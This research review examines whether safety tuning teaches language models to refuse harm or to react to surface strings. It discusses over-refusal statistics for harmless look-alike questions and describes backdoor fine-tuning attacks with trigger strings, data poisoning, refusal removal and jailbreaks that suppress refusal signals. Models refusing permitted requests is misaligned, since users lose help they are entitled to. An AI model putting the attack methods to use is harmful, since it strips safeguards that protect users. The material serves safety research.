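# Does safety tuning teach refusal of harm or reactions to particular strings? Evidence from fine-tuning attacks with triggers

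## Fine-tuning attacks, triggers and what counts as memorisation

Safety tuning trains a language model to decline harmful requests. The first and longest round of training teaches the model to continue text, most of it from the web. At that stage, the model will often continue a request for dangerous instructions by supplying them. Developers then train it further, either on example answers to imitate or on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Meta's Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests before this later training and to none after it.

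Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can fine-tune it, and some companies that keep their weights private sell fine-tuning as a service. A fine-tuning attack uses this access to undo the safety tuning, so that the model complies with requests it used to refuse.

Some fine-tuning attacks undo safety tuning only when a chosen string, the trigger, is in the prompt. Security researchers call this a backdoor. Without the trigger, the model still refuses harmful requests, so it can pass a safety test that doesn't include the trigger. Even when the trigger is a few meaningless words, a working attack is not enough to show that refusal was only a habit that some strings set off and others stop, rather than a response to harm.

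### What a refusal is made of

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) splits the refusals in a safety-tuning dataset into a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. It also separates what the person wants from how the question is worded. In most harmful requests both the aim and the wording seem harmful, so a model could learn to refuse from either. In a question like how to blow up a balloon, only the wording does. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained on statements and rationales together refused to answer that question, while the same model trained on rationales alone explained how to inflate a balloon. On XSTest-Safe, a test set of harmless questions that look harmful, the model trained on both parts complied 39% of the time and the rationale-only model 71%. Both models complied with only 2% of the harmful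 requests in one test set, though in another the rationale-only model did slightly worse, complying with 6% against 2%. Refusals of harmless questions like these are useful evidence that a model is reacting to wording, because the requests contain no harm to react to.

Qi, Panda and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat, the safety-tuned version of Meta's model, opened 96.1% of its replies to the 330 requests with a stock "I cannot" or "I apologize". Fine-tuning on harmful examples changed the probabilities of the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) far more than those of later ones, and six training steps raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), harmful fine-tuning of five models similarly lowered the probability that a reply opens with a refusal, from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07.

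In these results, the change is at the start of the reply. That is equally consistent with a model that learned only a stock phrase from safety tuning and with one that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones but shows the distinction in its first few words.

### An early triggered attack

In an early demonstration on safety-tuned chat models, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service. They tested it on 330 held-out harmful prompts (requests that did not appear in the fine-tuning data) from 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies forbid. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that received a 5. This rate rose from 1.8% for the original model to 91.8% after an attack with no trigger.

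They then trained a conditional version to comply with harmful requests that contained three arbitrary words and to refuse plain harmful requests. This model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of the plain test requests and to 63.3% of the same requests with the three words added, a difference of 195 requests. Tested only on the plain requests, it would have seemed nearly as safe as the original.

The test requests were new to the model, so it cannot have been reciting stored answers. The three words also affected requests they had never appeared with. The attack's training data included refusals, so it taught the model to refuse as well as to comply. The 4.2% figure for plain requests therefore cannot be credited to OpenAI's safety tuning alone.

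### Measuring success

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wants. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the standard formula for prompts that contain the trigger:

attack success rate = (triggered prompts on which the attack succeeds ÷ all triggered prompts) × 100%

For a harmful request, an attack succeeds if the model does not refuse. The success rate with the trigger is hard to interpret without the rate on prompts that lack it. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of such attacks, reports both, along with figures for the models before any attack. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, one attack succeeded on 90.91% of harmful requests with its trigger and 9.09% without it. Before the attack, the rates were 15.79% with a trigger and 10.53% without one, so the string had little effect by itself.

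After the same attack, Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 89.80% of the requests when the trigger was present, but it had complied with 84.47% before the attack, so there was little refusal to remove. The attack's larger effect was to teach the model to refuse when the trigger was absent, which lowered compliance to 57.92%. Four other attacks lowered it to between 51% and 62%.

Studies also differ in how they decide whether an attack succeeded. The simpler method is to look for stock phrases. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of 18 listed phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Other studies grade the content, usually with another model that reads the request and the answer together. Qi, Zeng and colleagues compared the two methods and found that phrase matching errs in both directions. Asked for an article linking vaccines to autism,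 GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote one that reported no such link. Phrase matching classed it as harmful, while GPT-4 gave it the most harmless score. Phrase matching also classed an answer explaining how to smuggle drugs onto a flight as a refusal because it contained the word "illegal". The two methods gave fairly close success rates for the triggered model, 56.67% by phrases and 63.3% by content, but differed more after fine-tuning on an ordinary harmless dataset, with 44.55% and 31.8%.

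The choice matters here because counting phrases fully measures the loss of safety tuning only if the tuning taught nothing but a stock phrase, which is the question in dispute. If it taught more, a model could lose the phrase and still decline, as Kim and Kim's rationale-only model does. Asked how to blow up a house, it replies that this is illegal and dangerous and suggests professional help for problems with the home. The reply, as quoted, contains none of the 18 phrases, so it would count as a successful attack.

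Counting refusal phrases can also miss a tendency to refuse that does not appear in the reply. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a safety-tuned model showed no detectable refusal on 658 rewritten prompts, yet in 99.7% of the pairs a fixed refusal sentence was more probable after the rewritten prompt than after the original. Its probability after the rewritten prompts was still only about 0.0002 (geometric mean), but that was millions of times higher than after the originals.

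### What the model learned about the string, and about harm

After a triggered attack, we can ask what the model learned about the string and, separately, what it had learned about harm before the attack.

The model has certainly memorised something about the trigger string. Nothing in three nonsense words suggests that harmful requests should now be answered, so the model must have learned that link from the training examples. It is unclear how much the link depends on that exact string.

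In the case of harm, the memorisation claim is that safety tuning attached a stock refusal to surface features of prompts, such as their vocabulary and format, and that what the person is asking for plays little part. One reason to take this seriously is that *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found that fixed refusals and arbitrary fixed strings produced similarly strong training signals. The rival claim is that the model learned to refuse harmful content, so that it responds to what a request is for, however someone words it, and the trigger switches this response on or off.

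A model that has memorised an arbitrary trigger string does not necessarily work by memorising strings in general, so the trigger is not evidence that refusal is memorised too. A night guard who is good at spotting dangerous visitors can also learn to let in anyone who gives a password, and we can't infer from this how the guard judged visitors before.

Conversely, an attacked model may no longer recognise harm even if it refuses plain harmful requests. The Mistral figures show that the attack's own data can teach a model to refuse them.

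### Any string, or only one

Questions about the string concern either string-choice sensitivity or trigger specificity. Let A(s, t) be the attack success rate of a model trained with trigger s and tested with string t. String-choice sensitivity is how much A(s, s) changes when someone repeats the whole attack with a different s. Trigger specificity is how far A(s, t) falls below A(s, s) in a single trained model, for strings t that resemble s. In a grid with training strings as rows and test strings as columns, sensitivity is the variation along the diagonal, and specificity is the drop from the diagonal to the other cells in the same row.

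Many strings can serve as triggers. Li and colleagues tried a made-up word, a phrase about a company and a phrase giving the year. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the success rates for harmful requests were 90.91%, 95.96% and 92.93%, respectively. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that generate text by filling in blanks, eight unusual English words each worked on at least 87% of 100 held-out prompts. Each word had its own target output, so the experiment doesn't cleanly compare strings, but it does show that a trigger doesn't need to be a very special string.

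Even so, a given attacked model need not react to many strings. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) studies small models trained on a harmless behaviour, agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a factual question when a trigger is present. The training also included decoys, phrases that share some of the trigger's wording but are paired with correct answers. Almost any phrase could have been the trigger, but this training pushes the model to distinguish the chosen one from similar phrases. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) also reports high near-trigger accuracy for a Llama model trained to comply when a trigger is present. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of prompts containing a similar but wrong string on which the model still behaves normally.

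So an attack can work with any string and still produce a model that reacts to only one. Before the attack, an arbitrary string has no particular connection with compliance, so one will do about as well as another. The attack connects the string in its examples with compliance, and the refusals in the same data give the model contrasting cases. In principle, an attack could also succeed only with certain strings but produce a model that responds to anything resembling them.

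### An invented example

Suppose an attacker has trained two safety-tuned models, A and B, to comply when the prompt contains "amber lantern". The figures below are invented and show the percentage of held-out prompts that each model refuses, graded by content. The harmless prompts, like the balloon example, are worded similarly to the harmful ones.

| Prompt | A: harmful | A: harmless | B: harmful | B: harmless |
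|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 96 | 58 | 95 | 6 |
| Exact trigger ("amber lantern") | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Similar string ("amber lantana") | 94 | 57 | 93 | 6 |
| Paraphrase of the trigger ("yellow lamp") | 95 | 58 | 94 | 7 |
| No trigger, request paraphrased | 41 | 12 | 92 | 5 |

In the first four rows, the two columns for harmful prompts are almost the same. Both models refuse without the trigger, comply when the exact trigger is present, and refuse again when the string is only close to it in spelling or meaning. These results show that each model reacts to "amber lantern" and to neither substitute, but they are consistent with both accounts of harm. A study that reports attack success only with and without the trigger fills in just the top two cells of a harmful column, which are not enough to distinguish A from B.

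The two models differ on the harmless prompts and in the last row, and neither comparison requires the trigger. Model A refuses 58% of the harmless look-alikes, and its refusal rate on harmful requests drops to 41% when the requests are paraphrased. Its refusals depend on the wording, as expected if it had memorised particular strings. Model B refuses few look-alikes and still refuses 92% of the paraphrased harmful requests, as expected of a model that had learned to refuse harmful content.

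Other results would be harder to interpret. If "yellow lamp" had cut refusals of harmful requests to 20%, the model would have picked up something of the trigger's meaning. That would not establish that its refusals depend on meaning too, because a stock refusal that a family of related phrases can suppress would give the same figure.

A more informative surprise would be if the exact trigger cut Model A's refusals of harmful requests to 5% but left its refusals of look-alikes at 58%. That would count against memorisation, because a model that reacts only to shared wording should treat the two sets alike. The argument is weaker if the wording of the two sets is not closely matched.

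With 100 prompts in each cell, a rate near 95% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the small differences in the table are too small to interpret. A bigger problem is that the attack itself teaches the model to refuse. A careful study would measure the refusal rates in the rows without the trigger both before and after the attack. If Model B had refused only 45% of the paraphrased harmful requests before the attack, the attack would explain the rise to 92%, and the original safety tuning would look much more like Model A's.

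## The case that safety tuning memorises a refusal pattern

The memorisation view holds that safety tuning ties a stock refusal to surface features of harmful prompts. It also explains why fine-tuning attacks need so little training. On this view, safety tuning leaves the rest of the model mostly unchanged, including its ability to write the harmful answer, so a short round of fine-tuning is enough to break the link between the prompts and the refusal. A trigger is then another surface feature, which the attacker has paired with a different response.

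Pang, Hao and colleagues argue in *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) that ordinary safety tuning mostly teaches models to associate harmful prompts with refusals, and that the resulting safety depends on a few opening phrases and on the kinds of attack in the training data. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* describes the stock refusal as an "outlier mode", an answer that would have been very unlikely from the original model and that barely changes with the prompt. Guo, Xu and colleagues conclude in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) that current safety tuning may rely heavily on "token sequence memorization" rather than on reasoning.

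### Learning a refusal like any other sentence

Refusals often begin with the same words. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* compares the first five words of the replies that two safety-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gave to 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of the replies to harmless instructions and more than 20% of the replies to harmful ones. Half of Llama's replies to harmful instructions began "I cannot provide information".

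That is not very surprising, since there are only so many ways to say no. In a more interesting experiment, the same researchers studied how a model learns to refuse. They fine-tuned a model on a mixture of harmful and harmless instructions, and varied the intended answers to the harmful ones. In one version the answer was always the same refusal, in another it was always the same fluent sentence unrelated to the request, and in a third each harmful prompt had its own safe response. They then measured how closely the model's replies matched the intended answers, both on the harmful prompts from training and on held-out ones.

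The model learned the refusal and the irrelevant sentence equally fast. In both cases its output matched the target almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, and the match was as good on held-out harmful prompts as on the training prompts. The speed of learning therefore did not depend on whether the sentence was a refusal, as the memorisation view predicts. The match was much lower for the responses written for each prompt, but this is weak evidence, because even a model that had learned to respond safely could not guess the exact words of a response it had never seen.

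Another measurement compares how strongly each kind of answer pushes on the model's weights before any learning takes place. The gradient for a target answer is the direction in which to change the weights to make that answer more likely, and its norm is the strength of the push. The researchers calculated it for Llama-3-8B on four harmful prompts, using only the final layer, which converts the model's internal state into word probabilities. In the table below, a higher loss means the model assigns the answer a lower probability. The cosine compares the direction of each answer's gradient with that of the fixed refusal, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

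| Answer the model should learn | Gradient norm | Cosine with fixed refusal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 58.56 | 1.00 | 6.74 |
| Arbitrary string | 54.37 | 0.30 | 7.09 |
| Refusal with a fixed explanation | 26.22 | 0.23 | 4.30 |
| Natural response to each prompt | 7.34 | −0.05 | 1.23 |

Training on the fixed refusal pushes the model about as hard as training on the arbitrary string, and both push it seven or eight times as hard as training on a natural response. The losses suggest this is because this model gives the fixed refusal about as low a probability as an arbitrary string, whereas a natural response is close to what it might have written anyway. A fixed explanation falls in between, so adding reasons to a template does not make it behave like an answer to the particular request.

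This supports the claim that a stock refusal is foreign to the untuned model. It is much weaker evidence about what in a prompt makes the model refuse, because the measurement concerns the answer and not the prompt. The cosine of 0.30 also means that the two pushes go in mostly different directions. The natural responses differ from the fixed ones in several ways, including length, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not separate these differences.

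### Whether a stock refusal is easier to lose

If a model learns a stock refusal only superficially, further training should remove it sooner than it would remove a safe answer that fits the request. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* tests this on three models that had not had safety tuning. Each was trained on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, with the harmful ones answered by either fixed refusals or natural safe responses. Another model wrote the natural responses after being told to analyse why each request was harmful and respond accordingly. All the models were then trained on 10,000 more harmless instructions, with no attack involved.

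A grading model rated the harmfulness of replies to the 520 requests in the AdvBench test set. The harmful rate below is the share of replies rated 3 or more out of 5. The last column gives the number of safe replies after the extra training as a percentage of the number before it.

| Model | Answers in safety tuning | Harmful rate before (%) | Harmful rate after (%) | Rise (points) | Safe replies kept (%) |
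|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusals | 49.26 | 74.83 | 25.57 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural | 28.83 | 58.73 | 29.90 | 58 |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed refusals | 23.87 | 86.50 | 62.63 | 18 |
| Mistral-7B | Natural | 10.54 | 70.10 | 59.56 | 33 |
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed refusals | 41.86 | 79.83 | 37.97 | 35 |
| Llama-3-8B | Natural | 35.07 | 60.61 | 25.54 | 61 |

The models trained on natural answers ended up safer than those trained on fixed refusals in all three settings, but they also started out safer. Whether they retained safety better depends on the measure. In percentage points, only Llama clearly lost less safety with natural answers. Qwen lost slightly more with natural answers than with fixed refusals, and Mistral lost about the same either way. But all three models kept a larger proportion of their initial safe replies when trained on natural answers.

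Natural answers do not look durable on either measure. Mistral's harmful rate rose from 10.54% to 70.10% after a round of harmless training, although its safety tuning had never taught it a stock refusal. Something other than the stock phrase must account for most of that increase.

An intermediate condition used an instruction-tuned model's unedited replies for safety tuning. The harmful rate then rose by 17.26 points on Qwen and 54.86 on Mistral, less than with either fixed refusals or the specially written natural answers. Qwen's unedited replies often share an opening, so if a shared opening made safety fragile, the harmful rate should have risen more with them than with the natural answers.

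The other retention results are mixed too. In training on preferences between answers instead of example answers, the natural method made the rise about four points smaller on Mistral, but about one point larger on Vicuna and six points larger on Alpaca, two older chat models. The best result for natural answers again comes from Llama-3-8B. After further training on school mathematics problems, its refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 67.7% to 34.2% with natural answers and from 60.6% to 16.2% with fixed refusals.

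The paper proposes more generally that safety lasts longer when the safe answers have lower surprise, meaning that the original model assigns them a higher probability. The correlation between surprise and later loss of safety was between 0.49 and 0.67 within each of the three settings, but only 0.28 across all three, so surprise explains only a small part of the differences in how much safety was lost. Overall, there is much better evidence that stock refusals are easy to learn than that they are unusually easy to lose.

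### The first few words of the answer

The best-known evidence for the memorisation view comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that safety tuning mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers. Their argument also draws on their finding that fine-tuning attacks change the same few tokens.

They took harmful answers written by another model and, at each token, compared the next-token probabilities of a safety-tuned model and its untuned counterpart. They measured the difference with KL divergence, a standard measure for this. The two models differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. So once a harmful answer is well under way, the tuned model tends to continue it much as the untuned one would.

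When they also made untuned Llama-2-7B begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The same opening reduced the rate for Google's Gemma-7B from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model trained on a lot of text already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun one. Safety tuning could therefore achieve almost all of its measured effect just by making such openings more likely.

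The training process plausibly explains why models would learn refusal mainly as a way to start an answer. People who write example answers do not write ones that start to comply and then refuse. In preference training, a model that always opens with a refusal never gets far enough into a harmful answer to be penalised. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that the later words of a refusal follow almost automatically from the earlier ones, so the model learns little from them and most of the learning happens at the start.

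Qi, Panda and colleagues also repeated a triggered attack with a training method that strongly discourages changes to the first five tokens of an answer. The attack success rate with the trigger fell from 90.9% to 10.9% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 82.3% to 1.9% on Gemma. The trigger seems to have worked largely by changing how the reply begins. That fits either account, since a model that detects harm might also show this in its opening words.

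Later work has kept the observation but narrowed its scope. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) uses it in a defence that identifies the tokens whose probabilities safety tuning changed most and keeps those probabilities steady during fine-tuning. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety of current models as shallow, but its own model assesses the request before deciding how to reply. In that model, the effect of the training spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision.

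*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the order of training examples strengthens safety tuning's effect deep inside an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average reduction in a token's log-probability was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the new one. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, even the standard method made a typical token in this range about 27 times less likely. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found that a model's internal signal of harmfulness persists, and even strengthens, further into an answer.

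The concentration in the first tokens therefore comes from the usual way of training, and it is a matter of degree. It also leaves a gap in the argument, because it does not explain how a model chooses which requests to refuse. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), the untuned model Olmo-3-7B tended to refuse when its replies began with "I'm sorry", but it refused safe requests, such as a question about stopping a Python process, as well as unsafe ones. A safety-tuned model that apologises for one request and answers another must have learned some way of telling them apart, and the token-by-token comparison does not show what that is.

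### Harmless questions that look harmful

If a safety-tuned model tells requests apart by their wording, it should refuse harmless requests that are worded like harmful ones. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence of such refusals. The researchers added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and trained three models on the mixture. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples was enough to make replies substantially safer on separate sets of harmful prompts. But with 2,000, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless questions, such as where to shoot a photo.

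The form of the request also affected whether models refused. Bianchi and colleagues turned the questions in their safety data into commands, so that "How do I...?" became "Write a guide to...". Models trained on the questions complied with harmful commands more often than models trained on the commands. A person who understood why the question was objectionable would object to the command too. The models did transfer some of what they had learned from one form to the other, though, so their refusals depended only partly on form.

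These were small, early models, and the researchers suspected that the false refusals arose because the safety data had too few harmless look-alikes. More recent experiments show that the wording of the refusals also affects how often models refuse harmless requests. Kim and Kim found that stock statements increase false refusals. In their experiments, moving the statement from the beginning to the end of otherwise similar training answers raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with the harmless look-alikes in XSTest-Safe from 39% to 60%. The harmful requests in training were the same in both cases, and compliance with unseen harmful requests stayed between 2% and 4%. Compliance with the look-alikes was also higher when the rationales in training named the objectionable act (80%) than when they only mentioned "such a request" (66%).

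This is some of the best evidence for the memorisation view, because changing only the answers changed how well the models distinguished between prompts. When the answers to all harmful requests open the same way, a model seems able to rely on cruder cues.

However, training on fixed refusals does not always cause more false refusals than training on natural answers. In a similar test in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, the model trained on fixed refusals refused 9.2% of 250 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, while the one trained on natural answers refused 9.6%. The results may differ from Kim and Kim's because these models saw nine harmless instructions for every harmful one, compared with four in Kim and Kim's experiment. Kim and Kim also counted partial refusals as failures to comply. No one has yet varied these factors separately, so it is hard to say how much of the false-refusal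 problem is due to the stock phrase.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, examined more closely which features of a prompt cause a refusal. (Their "refusal triggers" are harmless pieces of harmful training prompts, unrelated to an attacker's trigger.) They had GPT-4o remove only the harmful intent from the harmful prompts in a safety-tuning dataset. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally to retrieve them. GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless version at three increasing distances from the original, and the researchers tested a Llama-3 model whose earlier safety tuning had been removed.

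The model refused 3.63% of the harmless versions before new safety tuning and 71.37% after tuning on a mixture of refusals and ordinary answers. Light rewording barely changed the refusal rate, which was 70.56%. The rate fell to 64.26% for looser rewrites and 45.38% for the loosest, which left out some of the people, objects or actions in the original.

These figures partly support both sides. The model had learned to refuse harmless things only because they had appeared alongside harm in training. But light rewording did not reduce the refusals, so the model was not reacting to exact strings. It seems to have been reacting to something like the topic or situation, which is broader than a memorised string but still not the same as harm.

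Xue and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the harmless half of the training data. With about 22,000 ordinary instructions as the harmless examples, the tuned model refused 95.75% of a set of school mathematics problems, which don't look harmful. With 248 harmless examples built from the harmful prompts, it refused 0.99%. It still refused 56% of one set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, down from 96%, and its attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests rose from between 0% and 1.4% to between 2% and 8%. The model relied on crude cues at least partly because its training data never required it to use better ones. That is a fair criticism of much safety tuning, but it does not show that safety tuning can teach only crude cues.

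### Harm the model has to infer

The opposite test uses requests that are harmful but don't look it. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests, which they either stated openly or left for the model to infer from other material in the prompt. They counted a reply as safe unless it fully carried out the harmful request, so their figures are not exactly refusal rates.

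With short prompts and openly stated requests, every model was safe 100% of the time. When the models had to infer the same aims, the average fell to between 52% and 60%, depending on how much they had to infer. In very long prompts, the average was between 40% and 45% for inferred aims and 95% for openly stated requests. On inferred aims in short prompts, GPT-oss-120b stayed near or above 90%, while Gemini-2.5-flash was below 10%.

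A model that misunderstands a request might fail to refuse it, or might comply in a less harmful way. Fu and colleagues checked for this using harmless aims that had to be inferred in the same way. GPT-oss-20b worked out at least 95% of them, yet its replies to inferred harmful aims in the longest prompts were safe only 40% to 53% of the time. It was less likely to reply safely when it had to infer a harmful aim than when the aim was stated.

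They also tested two versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons before it answers, both of which had received safety tuning designed for such models. For each version, the table gives the percentage of safe replies and the percentage of refusals on XSTest prompts that look harmful but are not.

| Model | Stated harm: safe | Inferred harm: safe | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
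| Original | 72.0 | 34.2 | 1.6 |
| With SafePath | 100.0 | 82.3 | 41.2 |
| With STAR-1 | 100.0 | 55.0 | 36.4 |

Both kinds of tuning gave perfect results when a request stated the harm, but were less reliable when the model had to infer it. Both also made the model refuse more than a third of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. This is close to what we would expect if the model were reacting to how a request looks.

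But safety tuning also helped with inferred harm, by 48 points with SafePath and 21 with STAR-1. A reaction to harmful words in the prompt would not obviously do that. Part of the gain may come from a general tendency to refuse more, since refusals of harmless questions rose by about 40 points in both versions. General caution is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because that rise was almost the same in both versions while the gain on inferred harm was more than twice as large with SafePath.

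More time to reason also helped. With no change to its weights, GPT-oss-120b was safe on 27.0% of the inferred requests at its lowest reasoning setting, 64.6% at the middle one and 80.4% at the highest. In the written reasoning of the smaller GPT-oss-20b, the share of cases in which it failed to identify the harm fell from 72.7% to 13.0%. On the learned-harm view, the model knew what to refuse and needed time to notice it. But memorisation could also explain the gains, because a model that reasons at length may write out the harmful aim in plain words, which could then trigger a refusal tied to those words. Separating the two explanations would require testing whether the refusals depend on how the aim is worded in the reasoning.

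### The answer and the condition for giving it

Much of this evidence concerns the wording of refusals, and the memorisation view is largely right about that. Refusals are stereotyped, models learn them like arbitrary sentences, and their effect is strongest in the first few words. But this doesn't show that models also memorise when to refuse, because a model could give the same stock refusal whether it was recognising harm or reacting to particular strings.

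The condition has to be fairly general, because refusals carry over to harmful prompts that the model never saw in training. Pang and colleagues provide an especially good example because they are critics of refusal training. As a baseline for their own method, they trained small untuned models on 240 harmful requests with refusals, along with some ordinary conversations, and tested them on the 520 AdvBench requests, none of which were in the training data. The attack success rate fell from 94.42% to 16.73% on Gemma2-2B, from 85.77% to 5.19% on Llama3.1-8B, and from 65.58% to 3.27% on Qwen2.5-3B. They did not train a version on the conversations alone, so the conversations may account for some of the drop, but it would be odd if they accounted for most of it.

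*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* reports on a model trained to answer harmful prompts with an irrelevant sentence, which it then also gave in reply to harmful prompts it had not seen. The sentence has no connection to harm, so it can't have helped the model recognise the new prompts. The experiment is the best evidence that the answer is arbitrary, but it also suggests that the model picked up something the harmful prompts share. The reported figures cover only harmful prompts, so a model that gave the sentence in reply to every prompt would have scored just as well. But the training mixture included harmless instructions with ordinary answers, which should have discouraged that.

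Pang and colleagues then bypassed the usual opening refusal, and attack success on the same AdvBench requests went back up to 88.08% on Gemma, 59.04% on Llama and 41.54% on Qwen. The models could detect unfamiliar harmful requests quite well, but their refusals depended mostly on the opening words of the reply.

A model could refuse held-out harmful prompts by relying on a broad set of surface cues, because AdvBench requests state their aims openly and use much the same vocabulary as other collections of harmful requests. Success on these prompts therefore does not prove that the model has learned to refuse harm as such. The results do rule out the narrowest version of the memorisation view, that the model has stored particular prompts, but models may still go by topic and typical wording. The false refusals and the failures to recognise harm that must be inferred both support this broader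 version, though the improvement on inferred harm after safety tuning is harder to explain this way.

A short round of training could erase a memorised phrase, but it could just as quickly disconnect a real recognition of harm from the opening words of the response. The ease of removing refusals therefore doesn't help decide between these possibilities.

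## The case that the model recognises harm and the trigger switches refusal off

The model may represent harmfulness in general terms, so that requests for a poison recipe and a phishing email have something in common internally, however they are worded. Safety tuning would then link this representation to refusal, and a triggered attack would teach the model to interrupt that link when the trigger is present, without erasing the representation. If this is right, the representation should still be in the model after the attack, where researchers can look for it.

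If all refusals depend on the same link between recognising harm and refusing, the attack doesn't have to connect the trigger words with every kind of harm. That would explain why a few arbitrary words can make the model answer harmful requests they never appeared with in training.

### Reading a signal and changing it

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activation, and updates the list at each of several dozen layers. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property of the prompt, such as harmfulness, from these activations. One common method needs only two averages:

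harmfulness direction = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

The further a new prompt's activation lies along this direction, the more it resembles those of the harmful examples. Researchers often evaluate a probe by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

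A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers add the direction the probe found to the activations, remove it, or swap in activations from elsewhere, and see whether the answer changes.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found one direction in each model that strongly affected refusal, as Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) recount in *Localizing Safety Alignment*. Removing it suppressed refusals, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. Wollschläger and colleagues argued in 2025 that models have several such directions. The refusal direction came from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. Safety-tuned models mostly refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones, so this comparison cannot separate harmfulness from refusal, though many researchers assumed that the direction represented both.

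### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked at the cases where the two come apart: harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They read the activations of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 chat models at the last token of the user's request, and again at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some fixed formatting tokens. At each point they compared the activation with two averages:

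score = similarity to refused harmful requests − similarity to answered harmless requests

At the end of the request, the score depended mostly on whether the request was harmful. On average, harmful requests scored on the harmful side even when the model answered them, and harmless requests scored on the harmless side even when it refused. At the end of the prompt, the score instead depended on whether the model was about to answer or refuse.

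To check what the two directions represented, the researchers added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so it had to give an agreeable answer to report harm. Pushing Qwen2's activations along the harmfulness direction changed its answers about harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answers at "No". The other models gave similar results. This is good evidence for the first of the three claims, because a direction that only made refusals more likely would not have produced "Certainly".

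The evidence for the link is more uneven. Pushing harmless requests along the harmfulness direction made Llama-3 refuse up to 94% of them, but the effect was much weaker in Qwen2 and Llama-2. The harmless XSTest requests that the models refused are also a problem for the view, because the models' activations placed them on the harmless side. Something else must have caused those refusals, and Zhao and colleagues suggest shallow features of the wording, which fits the memorisation view. Refusal also depended on format. Without the closing formatting tokens, Llama-3 refused 58.9% of harmful requests instead of 96%.

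The models did not always register harm, either. Zhao and colleagues used the score to classify harmful requests that the models had answered, and it identified 93.9% of them in Llama-2, but only 59.3% in Llama-3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. They set the cut-off at zero and acknowledge that this may not be the best choice. Even so, the models may still have given some of those answers because they failed to recognise harm, rather than because they recognised it and failed to refuse.

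Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families. They also measured the signal along each direction during jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around refusals without changing the model's weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, a jailbreak that assigns the model a persona lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal high, much as the view predicts for a trigger. A jailbreak that rewrites the request lowered the harmfulness signal, and the model complied even though the refusal signal was active, so a high refusal reading does not guarantee a refusal. A third jailbreak, which disguises the request as code, lowered both signals.

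Both signals were high again while the model was writing its answers to the first two jailbreaks. By then the text included the harmful answer, so we cannot tell from this whether the model had recognised the request as harmful.

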